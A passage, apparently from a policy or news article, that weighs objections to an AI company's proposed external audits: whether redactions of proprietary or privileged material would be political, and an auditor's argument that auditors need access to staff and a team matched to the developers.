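The second objection is that Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. METR's heavily redacted October assessment was an early example of the difficulty. Letting a third party rule on disputed redactions would help, provided it could read the original.

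Chiodo also argues that documents alone aren't enough. An auditor given a million documents can do no more than one given none, he says, and mainly needs access to people. He would also match the audit team to the development team role by role, so that someone is competent to check each part of the work. That would make audits expensive, and qualified people are scarce. Chiodo audits AI companies, so he has a professional interest in larger audit teams, but his point about access to people is hard to dismiss. In the benefit case, an evaluator at the vendor could have heard the engineer object to the label on the day she raised it. The council would have learned of her objection only if the vendor had not classed it as proprietary.
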